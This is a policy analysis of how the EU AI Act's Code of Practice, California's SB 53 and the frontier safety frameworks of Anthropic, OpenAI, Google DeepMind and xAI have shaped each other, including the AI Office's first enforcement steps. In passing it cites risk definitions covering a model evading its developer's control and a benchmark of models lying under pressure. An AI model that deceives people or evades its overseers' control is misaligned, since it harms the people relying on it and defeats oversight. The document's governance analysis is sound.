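Anthropic went furthest. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, removed the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and turned some of those safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI points out that the old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals had weaker ones. The new policy starts from weaker promises about future models, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

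Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the change. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company also said the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not resolve the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

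Some of the safeguards for later thresholds also seemed to be more than a single company could achieve. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible". It had hoped government action would take over at that point, but that action had been slow.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. GovAI considers this a real problem and thinks it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. GovAI's researchers had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use it as an excuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical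 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he discusses whether the company broke its promises.

Anthropic kept its existing protections and added some checks. If a major reason for proceeding is that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk is relatively small, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations where stopping would not give the lead to a less careful company. It will delay if it has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match.

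Two months before it dropped the promise, Anthropic praised California's new AI law for ensuring that safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Anthropic revised its policy openly, but the revision shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. The revision did not automatically change Anthropic's legal position in the EU, because Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the Code's categories of systemic risk. A clause in a voluntary policy therefore matters under the Code only if the company also relies on it in the document it uses to comply.

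### Could such a clause satisfy Measure 4.2?

The text by Samwald and colleagues gives some support to a company that wants to rely on a rival's conduct. Measure 3.1 has signatories gather information that does not depend on their own model, and suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market. The drafters therefore expected competitors' models to have some bearing on risk. They also exempted a model from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, and companies use the same reasoning in their clauses on rivals.

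The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models supports the opposite conclusion. To use it, a company must have no reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. It must also know the reference model well, which usually rules out a competitor's model unless the competitor has published the weights. The drafters thus allowed comparisons with safe models, whereas the companies' clauses apply when a rival has released an unsafe one.

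Measure 4.2 also refers to the risks "stemming from the model". A company's model does not become safer when a competitor releases a dangerous one, and it becomes more dangerous if the company then relaxes its filters. At most, the company can argue that its model adds little harm because attackers would have found the same help elsewhere. This argument is strongest for abilities that are already freely available. It is much weaker if the competitor might soon fix its safeguards or withdraw its model, because the company's model would then be the easiest to misuse.

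The argument that a company would lose its lead by stopping fits Measure 4.1 even less well, because the measure has no step in which a company weighs a model's risks against the benefits of staying ahead. The Code does not expressly forbid such weighing, since it leaves "acceptable" undefined. But if weighing were allowed, a company could justify almost any risk by claiming that its competitors were worse, and the drafters asked signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

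A limited form of OpenAI's clause could probably satisfy Measure 4.2. The company would have to include and justify the clause in its Framework, and show for each affected model that the remaining risk was still acceptable after the adjustment. If weaker safeguards materially undermined the case for a model already on sale, OpenAI would have to complete a new assessment before making the change. Publicly announcing that a rival had lower standards would not be enough.

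Anthropic's current voluntary policy is harder to reconcile with the measure. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if its own contribution to the overall risk is limited, and it may still decide that the benefits justify proceeding. If it published such a conclusion about a model sold in the EU, it would have difficulty telling the AI Office that the same model's systemic risks were acceptable. The AI Office could use the published conclusion as evidence, which gives the company a reason to word it carefully.

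### What the Commission could do about lax criteria

The Commission does not have to accept a company's criteria. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could find that a company had kept to its Framework and still failed to mitigate systemic risks under Article 55. For now this applies mainly to newer models because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

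If a signatory loosened its Framework after a rival's release, the AI Office would receive the new version and the reasons for it. It could then request the evidence behind the change and, if that was not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model itself. Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation measures when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. A lax criterion in the Framework would not be sufficient without evidence about the model.

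Article 93 also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses, or one that has breached Article 55 intentionally or negligently. To defend such a decision in court, it would have to explain why the risk was too high, which nobody has yet done in general terms for these models. Its first such decisions would start to define an acceptable level of risk case by case.

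Before requesting a measure, the Commission can negotiate with the provider through what Article 93 calls a structured dialogue, in which the provider may offer mitigation measures of its own. The Commission can then make that offer legally binding. A company that had promised strong filters in its Framework could offer the same filters as a binding commitment, and it would then no longer be free to remove them in the Framework's next version because a competitor had removed its own.

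## How have the EU rules and the company frameworks changed each other since 2025?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all published new or revised frameworks since the Code appeared in July 2025, and several of these documents repeat the Code's terms. EU law now also influences the companies' frameworks, but its effect is hard to measure because California began requiring large developers to publish a safety framework in January 2026, and companies also revise their policies for reasons unrelated to either law.

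### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, from Amazon and Microsoft to small European developers such as Pleias. A twenty-second company, xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, as PPC Land reported. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are also not on the list.

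Far fewer than 22 companies have to apply the safety chapter, which the Commission describes as relevant only to a "small number of providers". According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk may still sign the chapter, but must then name the models it will apply the chapter to. The public list does not show which of the smaller companies did so. METR (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the chapter's signatories.

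Judging by the list in METR's comparison, seven of the 22 had published their own safety frameworks by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral had not, and it can follow the Code without publishing a full Framework because only the AI Office is entitled to see one.

Some companies explained their decision by pointing to the final text. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google wrote that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than the first draft. Signatories also have a continuing say through a taskforce they have set up, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Because the Code defines best practice by what providers accept, the taskforce's discussions could affect what the Code requires in future.

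### A deadline in California

According to METR, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and is stricter for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The law defines such a risk much more narrowly than the AI Act defines systemic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not include manipulation or discrimination.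 CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that several sets of rules, including New York's RAISE Act, likewise largely agree on methods, such as assessing risks and publishing safety protocols, but differ on what to govern.

The dates suggest that California's SB 53 prompted the first new public documents. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared company frameworks with the Code. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks still dated from that spring, although the companies' EU duties had applied since August. Anthropic then published its compliance framework in December, shortly before SB 53 took effect. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December, five months after agreeing to sign the EU chapter, and presented it as complying with the California law. The companies may have sent the AI Office confidential Frameworks earlier, so the public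 record shows only when they published.

OpenAI wrote one document for both laws, its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It is both the published framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of a fuller Framework for the EU. OpenAI keeps its voluntary Preparedness Framework as a separate document. Anthropic similarly has one compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" alongside its voluntary policy. In version 3.0 of that policy, Anthropic explained that it wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face".

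Google kept a single framework. A member of GovAI's staff welcomed this in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), arguing that the other two companies had not needed to separate their documents. Both approaches have drawbacks. A company can weaken a separate voluntary policy without changing the document it shows regulators, but if it has only one document, it has a reason to leave out any ambition it doesn't want a regulator to enforce.

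METR's template shows how one document can address both EU and California law. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code. In November, METR added California's requirements and marked which law each passage came from. It also suggested a light test each time effective compute doubles, the interval OpenAI had used in 2023.

### What the 2026 documents took from the Code

Before the Commission's powers began in August 2026, three leading signatories had published documents that can be compared with the Code's requirements for a Framework. xAI (2026) issued a new version of its framework on 30 June.

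| Required by the Code | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers for harmful manipulation | A critical capability level | None | None |
| Tiers for the other specified risks | Yes | Three for each risk | Mentioned but not defined |
| Allocated responsibilities | A short section that names no roles | The board of OpenAI's Irish company has oversight | Unnamed "risk owners" |
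| Check on the framework every 12 months | Yes | Yes | "Periodically" |
| Record of changes | Yes | Yes, with reasons | None |
| Estimated date of the next tier | None | None | None |

The Code lets companies publish only a summary, so a blank in the table does not prove a breach. But it does mean the public cannot see whether anyone has made the forecasts, which are one of the Code's most unusual requirements.

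OpenAI took the structure of its document from the Code, including risk tiers, safety margins, lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points" and an exemption for similarly safe models, which cites the Code's appendix. But it used its own thresholds for the tiers. The second biological tier is the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, including the comparison with tools available in 2021, and the top cyber tier is the same framework's Critical threshold.

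This reuse soon caused a problem because the Code requires at least one tier that a company's models have not reached. Once Astra met the Critical threshold, it was in the highest of the three cyber tiers published in May, so OpenAI needed to write a fourth unless the confidential Framework already had one.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation falls short of the Code more plainly. In May 2026, a year after it had stopped tracking persuasion, the company listed the risk again, but it called its approach "exploratory" and published no tiers. It estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three specified risks. The Code requires tiers for manipulation and does not offer monitoring as a substitute, even if OpenAI is right that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing a model beforehand.

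xAI changed its text the most. In December 2025 it had two risk categories, malicious use and loss of control. By June 2026 it had the Code's four, with footnotes crediting the Code, and it had copied the Code's steps for analysing a risk almost item by item, down to community consultations about a model's effects on vulnerable groups. The new version has sections on how xAI addresses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none on manipulation.

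xAI also removed two numerical limits in the same revision. It had promised to release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The MASK limit was very lax, but outsiders could check it because the benchmark is public. The biology and chemistry limit relied on an internal set of questions. The Code calls for measurable tiers, so it cannot be the reason xAI removed the limits. xAI may have kept them in a confidential version. If it did not, adopting the Code's language made its framework less specific, and the AI Office learns little from a document that restates the Code.

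Some of xAI's new wording comes from outside the Code. Its definition of manipulation risk, "models with high manipulative capabilities potentially being misused", is word for word the one Google published in April. xAI's document also shares the sentence "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" with OpenAI's May document. Companies now seem to borrow from one another's compliance documents as well as from the law. This could spread good methods quickly, but in this case xAI's document refers to risk tiers that it does not list.

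The wording of Google's framework suggests the influence of EU law. In a glossary added in April 2026, Google defines frontier models as models that "display significant generality" and have "high-impact capabilities", both phrases from Article 3 of the AI Act. Google also reassesses a later version of a model if new abilities could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the risks, which is close to the Code's test for updating a Model Report. Google does not credit the Code, though its list of documents that informed the framework now includes Anthropic's compliance framework for California.

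Google's new governance section matches a heading in the Code more closely than the substance under that heading. Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" but doesn't say to whom. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that a reader cannot tell who may block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### Which law caused which change?

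Harmful manipulation is the best test of the EU's influence, because the Code requires signatories to address it and California's law omits it. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but its page on voluntary commitments now includes the risk in that framework's scope. OpenAI restored a manipulation category it had dropped, and xAI added one for the first time. EU law very probably caused these changes, since all three companies are signatories that made them after the Code appeared, and California's law gave them no reason to.

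The Code's influence on Google is less clear. Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) credited continuing collaboration with experts when they announced that version. The Code may have prompted the addition, but two months is a short time to develop a new threshold, so Google may have started earlier for its own reasons.

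Some provisions have an obvious origin. OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary's board responsible for overseeing systemic risk because that subsidiary provides its models in the EU. It also decides every six months whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models, which the Code requires but California's SB 53 does not. OpenAI's promise to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days follows the California deadline, but the Code gives companies five business days to send an update to the AI Office.

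OpenAI combined EU and California law within single definitions. It uses the EU's term "systemic risk" for harms that include California's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its definition of loss of control begins with the Code's phrase about being unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and ends with California's list of crimes that a model might commit on its own. A company that relied only on California's figures would miss some risks the AI Act covers, such as threats to fundamental rights that cause no deaths or property damage.

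Nobody outside the companies can tell which law contributed more to several of the changes. Both laws require a review of the framework at least once a year, and both call for companies to assign responsibility for risk and report serious incidents, so a new governance section or yearly review in 2026 could be a response to either. Google's higher security standard for dangerous models could also be a response to the industry's concern about theft by insiders, which was already growing. The standard protects against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and the Code also calls for companies to plan for both.

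Other important revisions had little to do with either law. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause mainly because of competition, and OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra's cyber abilities and the break-in at Hugging Face had made the old version outdated.

OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began. It describes how the company "strengthened" its approach in line with EU rules. Most of the safety practices it lists, including system cards, outside testers and the Preparedness Framework, are older than the Code. The main exception is the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI also says that it contributed to the Code and that the Code builds on work the company had advanced.

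This is better evidence that company practice shaped the Code than that the Code changed OpenAI. OpenAI was writing for European customers and officials, and had reason to present compliance as a continuation of its existing practice. It does not name any model that it delayed, restricted or tested differently because of EU law. The clearest changes so far are in companies' documentation.

### The first months of enforcement

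Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. That is a small team to check the work of companies that may each release several frontier models a year, so it will probably have to rely heavily on the companies' own reports, examine only a few models closely and bring in outside experts.

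On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the tone has changed since the first year, when supervision was cooperative. The Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the Act's criteria, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. His firm's clients have an interest in how demanding the requests appear, but through his work he also knows directly how the Office deals with providers.

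Officials titled the requests "Simple request for information", probably reusing a familiar label from the DSA and competition law. Under those laws, the Commission can seek information either by simple request or by formal decision, and it cannot fine a company for ignoring a simple request. The AI Act makes no such distinction, so the Commission can fine a model provider that fails to answer.

It is unclear from the public information about the requests which standard the Office is applying. Legally, it has to be the Act, because the Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 55 but not for breaching the Code. But according to Mätzler, the Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, the Office is also using the Code to judge companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta, even though the Act lets them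 comply by other adequate means.

It is not publicly known whether the Office has tested any signatory against the signatory's own Framework. A small team could do this more easily than it could judge from scratch how much risk is acceptable. An official could ask OpenAI for its manipulation tiers, or ask xAI which tiers its staff review before a release. The answers would show whether the confidential Frameworks contain these details, which the public versions lack.

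The Office has also set up ways to get information that do not depend on the companies' reports. According to Mätzler, it launched one tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers, and gave firms that build on a model a way to report problems. It also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. An employee who knows that a company ignored its own Framework could now tell the regulator directly. This matters more than usual because the rules do not require an outside audit.

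### One product under both regimes

The AI Act and the DSA increasingly apply to the same product. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers content moderation on its chatbot service, Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. Anthropic accepts that the DSA covers some parts of the service but not others. It does not list the covered parts, but web search is probably one of them, because Anthropic reports blocking web addresses together with its search provider.

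Anthropic notes that the official reporting templates fit a chatbot poorly. They suit a service that removes its users' posts, whereas a chatbot writes most of the text itself. The company therefore also describes protections outside the DSA's scope, including how it trains Claude to refuse harmful requests and how its classifiers detect violations in real time.

The same kind of safeguard thus appears in two sets of documents for different purposes. In a Model Report to the AI Office, Anthropic would use its classifiers to argue that the risk of a biological attack is acceptable. Its public DSA report describes the classifiers as part of content moderation. Child sexual abuse material also comes up under both laws. The DSA treats it as illegal content on a service, while the Code has signatories consider it when they look for systemic risks from a model.

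Claude.ai's report falls under the DSA's ordinary duties, which apply even to services with fewer than 45 million users. The service can therefore be in the DSA's lower tier while the model behind it is in the AI Act's upper tier.

Another example of the overlap is Grok, xAI's model, which is available on X, a platform the Commission designated as very large in 2023. X must assess how its features, including Grok, affect elections, minors and fundamental rights, and it must pay for an outside audit. xAI must assess the model for risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, but it may do this itself. The two assessments can use some of the same evidence, because xAI lists monitoring public comments on X as one of its ways of detecting safety incidents.

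Under the AI Act's recital on embedded models, X's work under the DSA could count towards some of xAI's duties, and the Digital Omnibus also starts from the DSA's risk assessment. Neither helps much with the risk that someone uses Grok through another company's product to plan a cyberattack. For that risk, the AI Office has to rely on xAI's Framework and Model Report, which no independent auditor has to check.
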